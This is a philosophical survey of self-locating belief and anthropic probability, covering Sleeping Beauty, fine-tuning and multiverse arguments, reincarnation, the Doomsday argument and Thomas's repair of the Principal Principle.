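Robert Stalnaker's account of self-locating belief applies a similar idea much more widely. He disagrees with Lewis, who thought that someone could know everything about the world and still not know who he is. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates Lewis's position with Perry's example of Rudolf Lingens, an amnesiac in a library. However many facts Lingens reads there, he still doesn't know who or where he is, and that seems to be all he lacks. Stalnaker thinks that Lingens must also be ignorant of an ordinary fact about the world.

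On this view, the fact Lingens doesn't know concerns a particular thought or utterance. As the philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz explains it, when Lingens says "I am sad", he expresses the set of ordinary possible worlds in which someone sad produces that very utterance. His location can be treated the same way. This utterance occurs at Stanford in some worlds and at Harvard in others, and Lingens doesn't know which kind of world is actual. A description might not single out the utterance, because there could be a matching one in each library. The account therefore needs contents defined in terms of actual objects, which Schwarz calls haecceitistic, whereas Lewis's contents are purely qualitative. Schwarz regards this as perhaps the deeper disagreement between the two accounts.

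Stalnaker also thinks the problem arises whenever someone is uncertain or mistaken about an identity, not only in cases of self-location. He takes a similar view of Mary, the scientist in a thought experiment who knows all the physical facts about colour but has never seen any. According to a review of his book *Our Knowledge of the Internal World*, he rejects two standard treatments of the case because they can't avoid the conclusion that Mary lacks information, in the sense that she can't rule out some possibilities.

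On this account Lewis's two gods are impossible. A god who knew which world was actual would know which god was having *this* thought, and would therefore know which god he was. Lewis could answer that the god may know where each of the two thoughts occurs without knowing which one he is having. Stalnaker would have to reply that having the thought is enough for the god to pick it out. I don't see how either could persuade the other without first settling what it takes to think about a particular thing.

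One advantage of the view is that conditionalization needs little change, because learning who or where one is rules out ordinary worlds. The view also gives a simpler account of communication. When Lingens says that he is sad, a listener can come to believe exactly what he believes, instead of having to form a different belief that represents him from her own position.

But the account requires prior probabilities for worlds that differ only in where a particular thought occurs. In Beauty's case, tails now covers a world in which this awakening is on Monday and one in which it is on Tuesday. Thirders and halfers disagree about whether each of these worlds should have as much probability as the heads world or whether the two should share that amount, and saying that the worlds are distinct does not settle the disagreement.

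A recent argument on an online forum reaches a similar conclusion more quickly. According to this argument, a world where I am in one city is obviously different from a world where I am in another, so which person I am is just a fact about the world. If there is a copy of me in Paris and another in California, and I have no idea which I am, I should treat the question like a coin toss and give each city a probability of 1/2. On this view, the existence of the other copy makes no difference, and we don't need a special category of self-locating evidence.

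The answer of 1/2 is reasonable, but the case differs from a coin toss. Heads and tails exclude each other, whereas every repetition of the experiment has one man in Paris and another in California. "I am in Paris" and "I am in California" are alternatives only once we have picked out one of the men as "I". According to the forum argument, making the copies swap places would also take work and leave a different causal history, but this does not help if the two worlds have had their copies in opposite places from the start. Nor does it settle how to update when one hypothesis implies more copies than another, which is where the rules for self-locating evidence give different answers.

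### Roger and Universe One

Isaacs and colleagues use a simple case to show what is wrong with White's inference. There is either one universe, with the label "Universe One" on the outside, or there are two, labelled "Universe One" and "Universe Two". Nobody inside can see the labels. Roger lives in Universe One and says, "Let α be my universe." His name α therefore refers rigidly to Universe One, although he does not know this. (A developer who numbers a model's sessions in a log that the model cannot read puts its instances in a similar position.)

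The chance that Universe One has life is p, so the chance that α has life is also p. But credences, unlike chances, can depend on how we refer to things. Roger is certain that he is in α but not that he is in Universe One, so "α is Universe One" has a prior probability of less than 1, even though it could not have been false. It therefore doesn't follow that his prior credence in "α has life" should be p, or that it should be the same whatever the number of universes.

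The name α is harder to deal with than Beta, which referred to a universe with life whenever possible. It is unclear what α refers to in worlds where Roger does not exist, such as those in which no universe has life, and what probability Roger should assign to being in each universe. The example therefore shows that White needs a further argument for using p as the prior, not that p is the wrong prior. What White would have to argue depends on how one repairs the link between chance and credence.

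In a 2003 postscript, White himself gave up the name, writing that he regretted putting the argument in those terms, and restated it in the first person. On this version, an observation that I make supports a hypothesis only if the hypothesis makes it more likely that *I* would make that observation. The hypothesis that many people are rolling dice makes it more likely that someone will see a double six, but no more likely that I will.

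White then considered an opponent who says that many beings might have existed and that more universes contain more creatures, so I had more chances of being one of them. This is essentially Self Indication. White found the metaphysics dubious and thought the argument had an absurd consequence. If life is rare, an extra universe adds fewer conscious beings than it would if every universe had life, so by this argument the discovery of fine-tuning should weaken the case for a multiverse.

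Isaacs and colleagues point out that this is a mistake. Making life rarer reduces the expected number of conscious beings in a single universe by the same proportion. The expected number is four times as high with four universes as with one, whether each universe is certain to have life or has only a 1 in 10 chance of it. But White was right that fine-tuning makes no difference on this rule. It does make a difference on the other two. A 1 in 10 chance of life makes Self Sampling favour four universes in the four-colour example, and it raises the factor for Compartmentalized Conditionalization to about 3.8.

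Whether our being alive in this universe is evidence for a multiverse is a separate question from whether life's need for fine-tuning makes that evidence stronger. Hacking and White meant to deny that it is evidence at all, but all three rules imply that it is. The rules disagree about whether the need for fine-tuning makes the evidence stronger.

### What the theorems show

All three rules have serious problems, so White could hope that a better rule would agree with him. Isaacs and colleagues prove two theorems to show how hard it would be to find one. The theorems cover any rule that satisfies certain conditions, including rules that give unequal credence to live centres in the same world, as some interpretations of quantum mechanics seem to require. In words, the main assumptions are:

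- What any universe is like does not depend on how many universes there are or on what the others are like.
- Inhabitants of universes that are exact duplicates have the same evidence.
- The evidence does not favour one world over another if their inhabited universes match in every respect that matters to evidence.
- The agent is certain that there is at least one agent.

Here p is again the probability that a universe has life. The first theorem states that the evidence raises the odds of n universes against one, for any n greater than 1 and less than 1/p. For example, if p is 1 in 10, the evidence favours any number of universes from two to nine over one.

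In the proof for two universes, with p at 1 in 10, the probability that exactly one universe is inhabited is 0.1 if there is one universe and 2 × 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.18 if there are two. Supposing that exactly one is inhabited therefore multiplies the odds of two universes by 1.8. Under that supposition, the agent's evidence doesn't change the odds further, because it doesn't indicate whether there is also an empty universe. She also knows that if there is only one universe, it is inhabited, since she is in it. Given her evidence, the supposition therefore excludes only cases with two universes, so without it the odds of two must rise by a factor of at least 1.8.

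The other theorem removes the upper limit on n but needs an extra assumption, which is that if every universe were certain to be inhabited, the evidence would not favour a single universe. It then follows that the evidence supports any larger number of universes over one, and by a factor of at least

(1 − (1 − p)^n) / p.

This is as much support as we would get from learning only that life exists somewhere, and it approaches 1/p as n grows.

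Isaacs and colleagues do not claim that the extra assumption always holds. Self Sampling violates it if our universe has surprisingly few inhabitants, because we would then be a larger share of all observers if ours were the only universe. But White would find it hard to reject the assumption. If a double six on this roll is no evidence of many rolls, then it is hardly evidence that this was the only roll when we already know that every roll was a double six.

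The assumption of independence is easier to doubt. Suppose a god wants at least one universe to have life but does not care how many universes there are. A lone universe would then be much more likely to have life than any given universe in a large multiverse, and the theorems would not apply. The condition on duplicate universes is weaker than it may look, since it allows someone's evidence to depend on her surroundings as long as they are in her own universe. Isaacs and colleagues present both conditions as idealizations, and White also relied on the same kind of independence.

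### Schwarz's objection

In a 2026 blog post, *The tyranny of the objective*, Schwarz rejects the debate's starting point. He thinks that all ordinary information is perspectival. We learn through our senses that it is raining here and now, and the "objective" fact that it rains somewhere in the history of the world is an unusual by-product. He concludes that we should start with prior probabilities for centres, as in ordinary Bayesian reasoning, rather than starting with worlds and adding a special rule for self-location.

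Isaacs and colleagues have versions of their theorems for priors of this kind. Schwarz tests them on a simple case with one or two universes, in which an inhabited universe has exactly one observer and p is below 1/2. The evidence, E, includes the fact that the observer's own universe is inhabited but nothing about any other. The argument that E favours two universes has three premises:

- If there is one universe, the prior probability that exactly one is inhabited is p.
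- If there are two, that probability is 2p(1 − p).
- If exactly one universe is inhabited, E is equally probable whether or not there is an empty universe too.

Schwarz argues that no plausible prior over centres makes all three premises true. Which premises fail depends on whether a point in an empty universe can have positive prior probability. If it cannot, then given a single universe, the prior probability that this universe is inhabited is 1, not p. The premise about two universes also fails, because the priors no longer match the chances.

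If empty points can have positive probability, we can keep both premises about chances but not the one about E. In a world with one inhabited universe and one empty one, some of the prior probability goes to the empty point, where E is false. E therefore has a probability of less than 1 in that world, but a probability of 1 in a world with only the inhabited universe.

If each world's prior is shared equally among its universes, inhabited or not, then with one universe the probability that I am in an inhabited universe is p. With two, the probability that exactly one is inhabited is 2p(1 − p), and I am in that one half the time. The probability that both are inhabited is p². The total is p(1 − p) + p² = p. The second universe does not change the probability, so White can reach the verdict he wanted without a rigid name or identity across worlds, assuming only that "this universe" could have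 referred to an empty one.

Isaacs and colleagues keep all three premises by using a null centre, which stands for not being an agent. Schwarz describes this as a dummy centre that gets probability only in wholly empty worlds, and calls the result an entirely implausible account of rational priors. His description fits their recipe for Self Sampling but not their recipe for Self Indication, which gives the null centre some probability even in worlds with people. If worlds contain at most two observers, a lone observer gets half of his world's prior and the null centre gets the other half, whether or not there is an empty universe next to his, so all three premises are true.

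The disagreement is about whether an additional empty universe adds another way for me not to be anywhere. On the null-centre view it does not, since there is only one way of being no one. On the view that gives probability to empty points it does, because "here" might have been lifeless. The null-centre view seems right if the evidence is "I am alive", and the empty-points view if it is "this place has life". Schwarz has found a choice hidden in the theorems, but I don't think he has shown that Isaacs and colleagues make the wrong one.

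### Boyce's averages

Boyce, in *Fine Tuning Indexical Evidence*, defends White by reintroducing "this universe". He argues that "I exist in a fine-tuned universe" contains several pieces of information, including "this universe exists" and "this universe is fine-tuned", and that we should assess them separately. We cannot do that if we state the evidence only in the first person.

His framework starts from contexts, which are much like centred worlds. A statement with an indexical word can be about different things in different contexts. "This room exists" is about Room 1 if someone in Room 1 thinks it, and about Room 2 if someone in Room 2 does. Once a context fixes what the statement is about, its *absolute probability* relative to that context is the total probability of the worlds in which the statement, read that way, is true. These include worlds in which the subject is asleep or does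 not exist.

Someone who does not know which context she is in can't tell which absolute probability applies to her. She therefore uses a weighted average. If A_i(r) is the absolute probability of statement r in context i, and the weights w_i add up to 1, its *indexical probability* is

P(r) = Σ w_i A_i(r).

For a conditional probability, one averages before dividing:

P(r | k) = Σ w_i A_i(r and k) / Σ w_i A_i(k).

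If r has no indexical words, its absolute probability is the same in every context, so averaging does not change it. Boyce calls the version with equal weights Simple Averaging.

He applies it to a small model based on one of White's analogies. Two independent fair coin tosses, one for each room, determine whether Room 1 and Room 2 exist. If Room 1 exists, Una is asleep in it, and if Room 2 exists, Dua is asleep in it. For each sleeper who exists, someone rolls two dice and wakes her only on a double six. A woman who knows all this wakes up without knowing whether she is Una or Dua. What probability should she assign to both rooms existing?

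In Una's contexts, "this room exists" means that Room 1 exists, which has a probability of 1/2. The probability that both rooms exist is 1/4, so the probability of two rooms given that this one exists is 1/2. Adding that she is awake in it multiplies both probabilities by 1/36, so their ratio is still 1/2. The calculation for Dua is the same with the rooms exchanged, so the average is also 1/2.

| What she takes into account besides the set-up | Probability of two rooms |
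|---|---|
| Nothing more | 1/4 |
| Some room exists | 1/3 |
| This room exists | 1/2 |
| This room exists and I am awake in it | 1/2 |

The last two rows give Boyce's defence of White. The lucky roll corresponds to fine-tuning, and it adds nothing once Una takes into account that this room exists. The second and third rows show that the result depends on identity, since "some room exists" gives only 1/3. We got 1/2 by tracking Room 1 across worlds where Una is awake, worlds where she is asleep, and worlds with and without Room 2.

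Yet Self Indication also gives 1/2 without tracking identity across worlds, just by counting people who are awake. Exactly one room is twice as probable as two, but two rooms have twice as many expected awakenings. As Boyce notes, Simple Averaging becomes a generalization of Self Indication once we include the agent's total evidence.

Names like Beta seem to cause trouble for this approach. Suppose that separate fair coins decide whether the lights are on in two rooms, and that someone gives a name to Room 1 if it is lit and to Room 2 otherwise. The named room is lit in three of the four equally likely cases, so one's credence that it is lit should be 3/4. But in every context the name refers to one particular room, whose probability of being lit is 1/2, so the average over contexts is also 1/2. Boyce answers that a reflective agent also knows "I am in this context". Adding this knowledge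 limits each context to its own world and raises the average to 3/4.

If that information belongs in the lighting case, it also belongs in the case of Una and Dua. Under Simple Averaging, including it leaves the probability of two rooms at 1/2. Boyce also constructs averaging versions of Self Sampling and Compartmentalized Conditionalization, which give each context less weight if it shares its world with others. Under both, the probability falls slightly, to 71/143, or about 0.497. If every sleeper is certain to wake, it falls to 1/3. This is a version of the Doomsday argument, because the more contexts a world has, the less likely one is to be in this particular context. Under these rules, fine-tuning matters only because it makes that effect smaller. Boyce sees no good reason for a rule that gives contexts in less crowded worlds a smaller share, and concludes that the prospects for a distinctive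 fine-tuning argument are poor.

His general proof for Simple Averaging assumes that learning that a particular universe exists is equally strong evidence about how many universes there are, whichever universe it is. This is true of the two rooms but not of Roger's case, since Universe Two exists only if there are two universes. If one universe and two are equally likely at first, and each inhabited universe has one observer, Simple Averaging gives two universes a probability of 5/8 given that this universe exists and 2/3 given the total evidence. So the total evidence does give two universes some additional support, though the rarity of life affects neither probability.

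### Is the existence of this universe evidence?

In Boyce's model the probability of two rooms still doubles, from 1/4 to 1/2, but the increase is attributed to a different piece of information. Rodney Holder made a related point against White in 2002, arguing that our universe was more likely to exist, and so more likely to be fine-tuned, if there are many universes. Kai Draper, Paul Draper and Joel Pust answered in 2007 that White treats the existence of our universe as background information. White was assessing an argument from fine-tuning, and whether the mere existence of our universe supports a multiverse is a separate question.

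Boyce agrees with them. He says that an argument from the existence of this universe is a cosmological argument, which may well be a good one but isn't the argument White attacked. Asking what fine-tuning adds is fair to White, because his opponents treat the discovery that life needs very precise constants as crucial to their case. On Simple Averaging, the discovery adds nothing.

But this supports Hacking's comparison less than it seems to. The gambler could see that this roll was about to happen before he knew the result, so its existence was part of his background information. We had no such advance knowledge of our universe, and know that it exists only from living in it. Anyone estimating the probability of a multiverse should take into account both that this universe exists and that we live in it. If its existence is evidence for other universes, we should raise our credence in them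 even if nobody calls this a fine-tuning argument.

How far to raise credence in a multiverse depends on how likely this universe, α, was to exist on each hypothesis. In the model with two rooms, the coins determine this probability, but nothing comparable determines it for universes. If α was certain to exist whatever else did, its existence is no evidence for a multiverse. If each universe in a multiverse was another chance for α to exist, its existence may be strong evidence. Tracking identity across worlds therefore requires information about α that physics does not provide.

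### Does being alive support reincarnation?

*Immortal Beauty* (Jäger 2021) examines what happens when people treat their own existence as evidence about how often they exist. It begins with Michael Huemer's argument that your being alive now is overwhelming evidence that you will live again. Suppose that time has no beginning or end, that you can live only once, and that you were no more likely to be born in this century than in any earlier one. Then the probability that you were born in this century is zero, because if it were positive, each of infinitely many earlier centuries would have at least the same probability, and the sum would exceed 1. But if you live again and again without end, the probability that you are alive in this century can be positive.

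Jäger replies that the argument depends on how we understand "this century". If it just means *now*, there is no reason to treat all centuries alike, because I can plausibly know "I am alive now" without evidence, but not "I was alive five centuries ago". Huemer's reasoning requires the evidence to be about a particular century, t. But then I learn both that I am alive at t and that t is now, and this cancels the support.

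A finite case shows why. Suppose that there are 100 centuries and that you are alive in exactly one of them or exactly ten. The probability that you are alive at t is 1/100 on the first hypothesis and 1/10 on the second. If you live only once and are alive at t, then t must be now. If you have ten lives, including one at t, the probability that you are now living that one is 1/10. Your total evidence, that you are alive at t and that t is now, therefore has a probability of 1/100 on both hypotheses, so you have learned nothing about how many lives you have.

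The case would be different if you picked a century at random, looked it up in an alien database of everyone who has ever lived, and found yourself listed. The listing would support the hypothesis that you have many lives, because you would not be learning that the century is the present one. As with White's α, we have to consider how the name came to be attached to our own position, as well as how probable it is that the named thing has a certain property.

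Jäger then gives his own reincarnation argument, which doesn't depend on naming the century. God creates a universe with an infinite past and future and tosses a fair coin. On heads, Beauty lives in one century, and on tails she lives in infinitely many, with no memory of her other lives. She knows all this but not how the coin landed. Jäger argues that thirders about Sleeping Beauty must be certain that the coin landed tails.

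He arrives at this by changing the original case in small steps. First, Beauty's single awakening on heads may fall on Monday or Tuesday, and she is not told which. Next, the experimenters create her for the experiment, so she has no credence from the Sunday before. Then, instead of putting her to sleep between the two awakenings on tails, they kill her and reincarnate her. Finally, tails leads to m lives instead of two. A thirder's credence in heads should then be 1/(m + 1), which approaches zero as m grows.

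A thirder is most likely to resist the step that removes Sunday, since some accounts derive Beauty's credence on waking from what she believed the day before. Jäger considers it a defect in such accounts if they give no answer when there was no day before, and this seems right. One could also question the step from large finite numbers to infinity, but even without it a thirder should be practically certain of tails when m is very large.

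The argument therefore affects Self Indication and any other rule that makes being alive now more probable if one has more lives. It does not affect halfers. In the finite version, it also does not affect Self Sampling or Compartmentalized Conditionalization if all of Beauty's lives give her the same evidence and no one else exists, because neither rule then gives tails any extra weight.

Even thirders need not expect to be reincarnated in real life. Suppose there are as many lives on heads as on tails, with the same experiences, but on heads each life belongs to a different person. Jäger's small version adds a woman called Twin, who wakes on Tuesday if the coin lands heads, with memories just like Beauty's. Two awakenings now fit Beauty's evidence whichever way the coin lands, so Self Indication gives heads a probability of 1/2. Our own situation is more like this one, because we estimate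 the number of conscious bodies mainly from physics and theories of consciousness, and the estimate depends little on who occupies them. An exception would be a theory with a limited supply of souls, on which a ban on reincarnation would also limit the number of conscious lives, but Jäger considers that far-fetched.

Beauty gets evidence for reincarnation in the case with Twin only if she gives more weight to a world because more of its lives are hers. Jäger knows of only one way to defend this extra weight, which is to say that Beauty knew who she was on Sunday and should still believe it when she wakes, ruling out that she is Twin. But a rule that preserves that belief would probably also preserve her Sunday credence of 1/2 in heads.

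## The view that identity matters to chance but not to credence

White asked how likely one particular universe, α, was to have life. This is a sensible question about chance, because chances attach to particular things. If a coin toss decides which of two sheds Carlos will sit in, he has a 1/2 chance of being in Shed 1, whatever anyone calls him. But Roger did not know which universe α was, so it did not follow that he should set his prior credence in "α has life" equal to the chance that α has life.

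In *Doomsday and Objective Chance*, Thomas (2021) treats this kind of mismatch as a general feature of chance and credence. The chance that something happens to an individual stays the same however we refer to that individual, so to state it we have to track the individual across possible worlds. Rational credence depends on what an agent can work out from thought and evidence, and she may not know that two names refer to the same thing. Thomas proposes a rule connecting chance and credence that does not require the agent to identify herself in more than one world.

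### The Principal Principle

Lewis introduced the usual connection between chance and credence in *A Subjectivist's Guide to Objective Chance* (1980). If you are sure that a coin has a 50 per cent chance of landing heads on its next toss, your credence in heads should be 50 per cent. It should stay there even if you learn that the coin is lopsided and has landed heads in 86 of 100 earlier tosses, provided that you remain sure of the chance, because such evidence bears on the outcome only by bearing on the chance. If you are unsure of the chance, your credence should be the average of the possible chances, weighted by your credence in each. For example, someone with credences of 27, 22 and 51 per cent that the chance of heads is 50, 35 and 80 per cent respectively should have a credence of 62 per cent in heads.

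Lewis called his rule the Principal Principle. If C is a reasonable initial credence function, X is the proposition that the chance of A at a certain time is x, and E is any admissible evidence compatible with X, then:

C(A | X and E) = x

The word "admissible" excludes evidence that bears on the outcome more directly, such as a reliable witness's report that the coin landed heads. X must also state the chance as a number. If x could be "the chance of A, whatever it is", X would be trivially true, and you would have to match your credence to a chance you knew nothing about.

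Thomas starts from a version that he finds in Meacham (2010) and in unpublished work by Frank Arntzenius. It uses the chance of H *given* the agent's evidence:

ur(H | E and "the chance of H given E is p") = p

This version does not need a separate clause about admissibility. If E includes the fact that the coin landed heads, then the chance of heads given E is 1, and so is the credence. This version also allows for chances in a deterministic world. Given a rough description of how someone tosses a coin, the chance of heads may be 1/2, even though it would be 0 or 1 given the exact state of every particle.

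### Topper and the two sheds

Thomas describes two cases in which this rule goes wrong. In one, Suzy is about to toss a fair coin and introduces the name "Topper" for whichever side will come up. She intends the name to stand for that same side in every possible world. She can be certain that Topper comes up because of how she introduced the name. But Topper is either heads or tails, and each has a 1/2 chance of coming up, so she also knows that Topper's chance is 1/2. The rule therefore implies that she should be only half confident of something she knows for certain.

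The other case involves "I" and "this". Carlos and Ramon are twins, and a fair coin decides which of them sits in Shed 1 and which in Shed 2. Both sheds are dark. Just before noon, partial amnesia leaves each twin sure of the set-up but unsure which twin he is, which shed he is in and how the coin landed. Carlos can reason that if he is Carlos and this is Shed 1, the chance that he is in this shed is the chance that Carlos is in Shed 1, which is 1/2. The chance is also 1/2 if he is Ramon or if this is Shed 2. So he knows he had a 1/2 chance of being in this shed, yet he is certain that he is in it.

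Thomas explains both cases with two-dimensional semantics, a theory of meaning that David Chalmers developed. The theory uses scenarios as well as possible worlds. A scenario is a way things might turn out to be, for all that anyone can tell by thought alone, and it determines both which world is actual and what our words stand for. In a scenario where heads comes up, "Topper" stands for heads, so "Topper comes up" is true in exactly those worlds where heads comes up, including worlds that are not actual.

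| If the coin actually lands | "Topper comes up" is true in | "Heads comes up" is true in |
|---|---|---|
| Heads | Worlds where it lands heads | Worlds where it lands heads |
| Tails | Worlds where it lands tails | Worlds where it lands heads |

In both rows, Suzy can be certain that "Topper comes up" is true because it is true in the actual world, but its chance is 1/2 because it is true in only one of two equally likely kinds of world.

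A neutral hypothesis is true in the same set of worlds whichever scenario is right. "Heads comes up" is plausibly neutral, unlike "Topper comes up". If we apply the Principal Principle only to neutral hypotheses, Suzy's problem disappears, and she can still work out how confident to be that Topper is heads. She knows by thought alone that Topper is heads if and only if heads comes up. Since "heads comes up" is neutral and has a chance of 1/2, she should have credence 1/2 that heads comes up, and therefore also that Topper is heads.

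### Evidence that picks out one centre in each world

A rule restricted to neutral evidence would hardly ever apply. Suppose Carlos is sitting and Ramon is standing. "I am sitting" is true in a scenario where I am Carlos and false in one where I am Ramon, although the same world is actual in both. No neutral hypothesis can distinguish these scenarios. "Someone is sitting" is neutral but leaves out who is sitting. So the restricted rule would constrain only people with no idea who, where or when they are. Thomas thinks a rule about chance should begin with ordinary people, who know these things.

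Lewis noted that a full treatment would use centred worlds to account for people who know what sort of world they live in but not where they are in it, though he set this complication aside. Thomas suggests that this caused no problems in Lewis's examples because each person's evidence already identified a single centre in every world consistent with it.

Evidence is *fully self-locating* if it leaves at most one live centre in each world. A hypothesis of the form "I am G" is *merely self-locating* relative to background evidence E if, in each world compatible with E, exactly one of the centres that E leaves live fits it. Learning such a hypothesis tells an agent where she is without excluding any world. Let f be the chance function that the agent knows to be correct, and let ur_f be her ur-prior conditional on that knowledge. The repaired principle is that if E and H are neutral, and "I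 am G" is merely self-locating relative to E, then:

ur_f(H | E and I am G) = f(H | E)

The centres that fit G in different worlds need not belong to the same person. "I am the tallest person alive" could be merely self-locating even if a different person is the tallest in each world, as long as there is always exactly one. Thomas also allows for people who don't know the exact time. We can count minutes or days instead of instants, as long as the evidence fixes the time equally precisely however the world turns out.

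### One third by way of the first and last awakenings

On Sunday night, Beauty knows who she is and what day it is. Exactly one centre fits her evidence whether the coin lands heads or tails, so her credence in heads should be 1/2. The same is true after she wakes and learns that it is Monday, so her credence should again be 1/2. When she first wakes, the principle does not apply directly, because two centres fit her evidence if the coin landed tails.

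But it does apply to what she might learn next. She could learn that this is her first awakening, which means it is Monday, or that it is her last, which means it is Monday if the coin landed heads and Tuesday if it landed tails. Each hypothesis fits exactly one awakening in each world, so her credence in heads should be 1/2 conditional on either. The first case implies that "heads and Monday" is as probable as "tails and Monday", and the second implies that it is as probable as "tails and Tuesday". All three are then equally probable, so her credence in heads should be 1/3.

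Elga's argument for 1/3 assumes that Beauty should be indifferent between Monday and Tuesday if the coin landed tails, because nothing in her evidence favours either day. Thomas derives this indifference from the link with chance. This avoids the worry that equally balanced evidence might not justify a precise credence in either day, but only a vague attitude to both.

Halfers can resist the argument for 1/3 at different points. Lewis, replying to Elga in 2001, held that learning it is Monday gives Beauty inadmissible evidence about the coin. Thomas answers that her position on Monday, once she knows the day, is very like her position on Sunday, when everyone agrees that the chances apply. Double halfers can appeal to Compartmentalized Conditionalization, which gives heads 1/2 whether Beauty knows that this is her first awakening, knows that it is her last, or knows neither. So agreeing that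 the chances should guide anyone with fully self-locating evidence doesn't lead to 1/3 by itself. One also has to accept that Beauty should conditionalize when she learns which awakening this is, and double halfers reject that.

### Proportionality

The reasoning in Beauty's case works generally. Take any two live centres in different worlds. The hypothesis that you are at one or the other picks out one centre in each of the two worlds, so your credences in them must have the same ratio as the chances of those worlds. It follows that two live centres in the same world get equal credence, since each has the same ratio to a centre in some other world. Adding these credences up gives a rule that Thomas calls Proportionality. For neutral E:

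ur_f(I am F | I am G and E) = N(F and G | E) / N(G | E)

To find N, the expected number of centres that fit a description, we multiply the number in each world by the chance of that world and add the results. On waking, Beauty knows that she is at one of her awakenings. There is one if the coin lands heads and two if it lands tails, so the expected number is 1/2 × 1 + 1/2 × 2 = 3/2. Heads contributes 1/2 to this total, which is 1/3 of it.

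Proportionality differs from averaging the *share* of Gs that are F. It divides one expected number by another, and so gives more weight to worlds with more awakenings. Averaging the share does not add this weight. All of Beauty's awakenings are heads awakenings if the coin lands heads, and none are if it lands tails, so the expected share is 1/2.

Thomas's proof compares centres in one world by way of a centre in another, so it assumes that some neutral hypothesis has a chance strictly between 0 and 1 given E. Lewis's two gods know exactly which world they live in, so the repaired principle alone doesn't require either of them to give a credence of 1/2 to being on the tallest mountain. Thomas thinks it would be odd if Proportionality held in every other case and failed there. That seems reasonable, but the argument for equal credence in such cases is then an analogy with the other cases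 rather than a derivation from chance.

### The Doomsday argument

The philosopher John Leslie set out the Doomsday argument in 1992 and credited it to Brandon Carter. In Thomas's version, there is a 1/2 chance that humanity dies out early, after 100 billion people have lived, and a 1/2 chance that it lasts until 100 quadrillion have. I know this and then learn that I am the 70 billionth person to be born. How confident should I be that humanity will die out early?

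According to the argument, I should start by considering myself equally likely to be any of the people who ever live. My probability of being the 70 billionth person is then 1 in 100 billion if humanity dies out early and 1 in 100 quadrillion if it dies out late. The first probability is a million times the second, so if I began with even odds, learning that I am the 70 billionth person moves them to a million to one in favour of an early end.

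Thomas rejects the starting point. Each world has exactly one 70 billionth person, so if everyone lives equally long, as he assumes for simplicity, my evidence is fully self-locating *after* I learn my place in the order. The chances apply at that stage, so my credence in an early end should then be 1/2. Before that, when I knew only that I was one of the people, by Proportionality I should have been a million times as confident of a late end as of an early one.

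| Rule | Early end, before learning my place | Early end, after learning it |
|---|---|---|
| Self Sampling | 1/2 | about 0.999999 |
| Self Indication and Proportionality | about 0.000001 | 1/2 |
| Compartmentalized Conditionalization | 1/2 | 1/2 |

Thomas accepts odds of a million to one, though they seem extreme for someone who knows only that the chances are even. His reason is that such a person would have almost no information about who or when she is, and we have little reason to trust our sense of what is plausible in that condition. No real person starts with so little information. If an early and a late end to humanity differ only in whether some future catastrophe happens, I already know that I was born before it. That rules out every place in the birth order that exists only if humanity survives longer, so learning my exact place should make little difference.

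This answer blocks an argument from *chances* at an early step. Someone might instead say that the two outcomes are equally plausible, without having any chance in mind. Thomas replies that such judgements usually assume that we know where we are. An angel who has not yet looked at how the universe is going may find the outcomes equally plausible, but he knows that he is in heaven. If the judgement concerns someone who already has self-locating evidence, the argument fails at the start. If it concerns someone who has none, Thomas concedes that the argument may succeed, but he doubts that we have much grasp of what is likely from that position.

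### How it compares with Self Indication and Self Sampling

When the prior probabilities of worlds match their known chances, Proportionality gives the same probabilities as Self Indication. So if a coin toss had decided which of the two cosmologies was true, the presumptuous philosopher would be just as sure of the larger one under Proportionality as under Self Indication.

Thomas objects to the usual reasons for Self Indication. Paul Bartha and Christopher Hitchcock told what they called a just-so story, in which chance selects who will exist from a stock of possible people, so each possible person is more likely to exist if there are more places. Thomas points out that even if this were true, I might still know by thought alone that I exist, much as Suzy knows that Topper comes up. My existence would then have a chance below 1 but could not be evidence for anything. The story also does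 not help with Beauty, who is unsure which part of her own life she is in. Proportionality favours worlds with more live centres without treating "I exist" as a discovery.

Self Sampling also gives equal credence to centres in the same world, but it matches the chances earlier, when it sets the priors of whole worlds. *Indifference and Bias in Self-Locating Probability* (Dogramaci, Goldstein and colleagues 2026) describes a case in which Beauty sees red walls on Sunday and green walls whenever she wakes during the experiment, and no one else exists. Counting Sunday, the heads world has two centres with a prior of 1/4 each, and the tails world has three with 1/6 each. When Beauty sees red on Sunday, Self Sampling gives heads a credence of 3/5, although no one has tossed the coin yet and she knows that it is fair.

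Dogramaci and colleagues distinguish deferring to chance in the ur-prior from deferring to it once one knows where one is. Self Indication does both by using the null centre, which lets "I exist" count as evidence. Thomas defers to chance only once one knows where one is. Dogramaci and colleagues describe an equivalent option in an appendix, where they weight each world's prior by its population and then apply Self Sampling, which gives 1/3 for Beauty. So thirders and Self Samplers mainly disagree about the stage at which chances constrain credence. Thomas's reason for choosing the later stage is persuasive, since we know how to use chances from cases where we know where we are, and it is hard to say how someone who doesn't know should use them.

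Infinite worlds are still a problem for Thomas, because the fraction in Proportionality has no definite value if the expected number of Gs is infinite. But he can hold that two centres deserve equal credence even if a world contains infinitely many others, because he can compare centres two at a time.

### What the position depends on

Thomas uses two-dimensional semantics without defending it, and hopes that its critics can make the same points in their own terms. He notes that most of the paper could use Lewis's centred worlds instead. The harder requirement is to describe the set-up in neutral terms, which exclude proper names, indexicals and words for natural kinds such as "water". This is easy enough for coins and sheds, but for a complete scientific theory one would need some way to tell which of its terms are neutral.

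The position also requires that chances for particular individuals make sense, but it does not require haecceitism. Lewis describes someone who chooses each turn in a labyrinth by tossing a coin, and whose chance of reaching the centre by noon falls from 42 to 26 per cent when she strays. When he explains how such chances vary between worlds, he says he is speaking loosely, as if the same person could inhabit several worlds. He can replace that person with her counterparts. Thomas needs only that Carlos could, in some sense, have been in the other shed.

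Thomas also assumes that agents should update with an ur-prior, so Beauty's credence of 1/2 on Sunday does not constrain her credence when she wakes. He calls this a working hypothesis and says he knows of no comparably adequate alternative.

Other philosophers have repaired the Principal Principle differently. Wilhelm, in *Centering the Principal Principle*, derives an absurd result by applying Lewis's original version to someone in Beauty's position. Suppose the chance of heads, 1/2, fixes both her credence in heads on waking and her credence in heads given that it is Monday. Heads implies that it is Monday, so the second credence equals the first divided by her credence that it is Monday. Both can be 1/2 only if she is certain that it is Monday, though a Tuesday awakening would feel exactly the same. Thomas avoids the result by denying that the chance fixes her credence when she first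 wakes.

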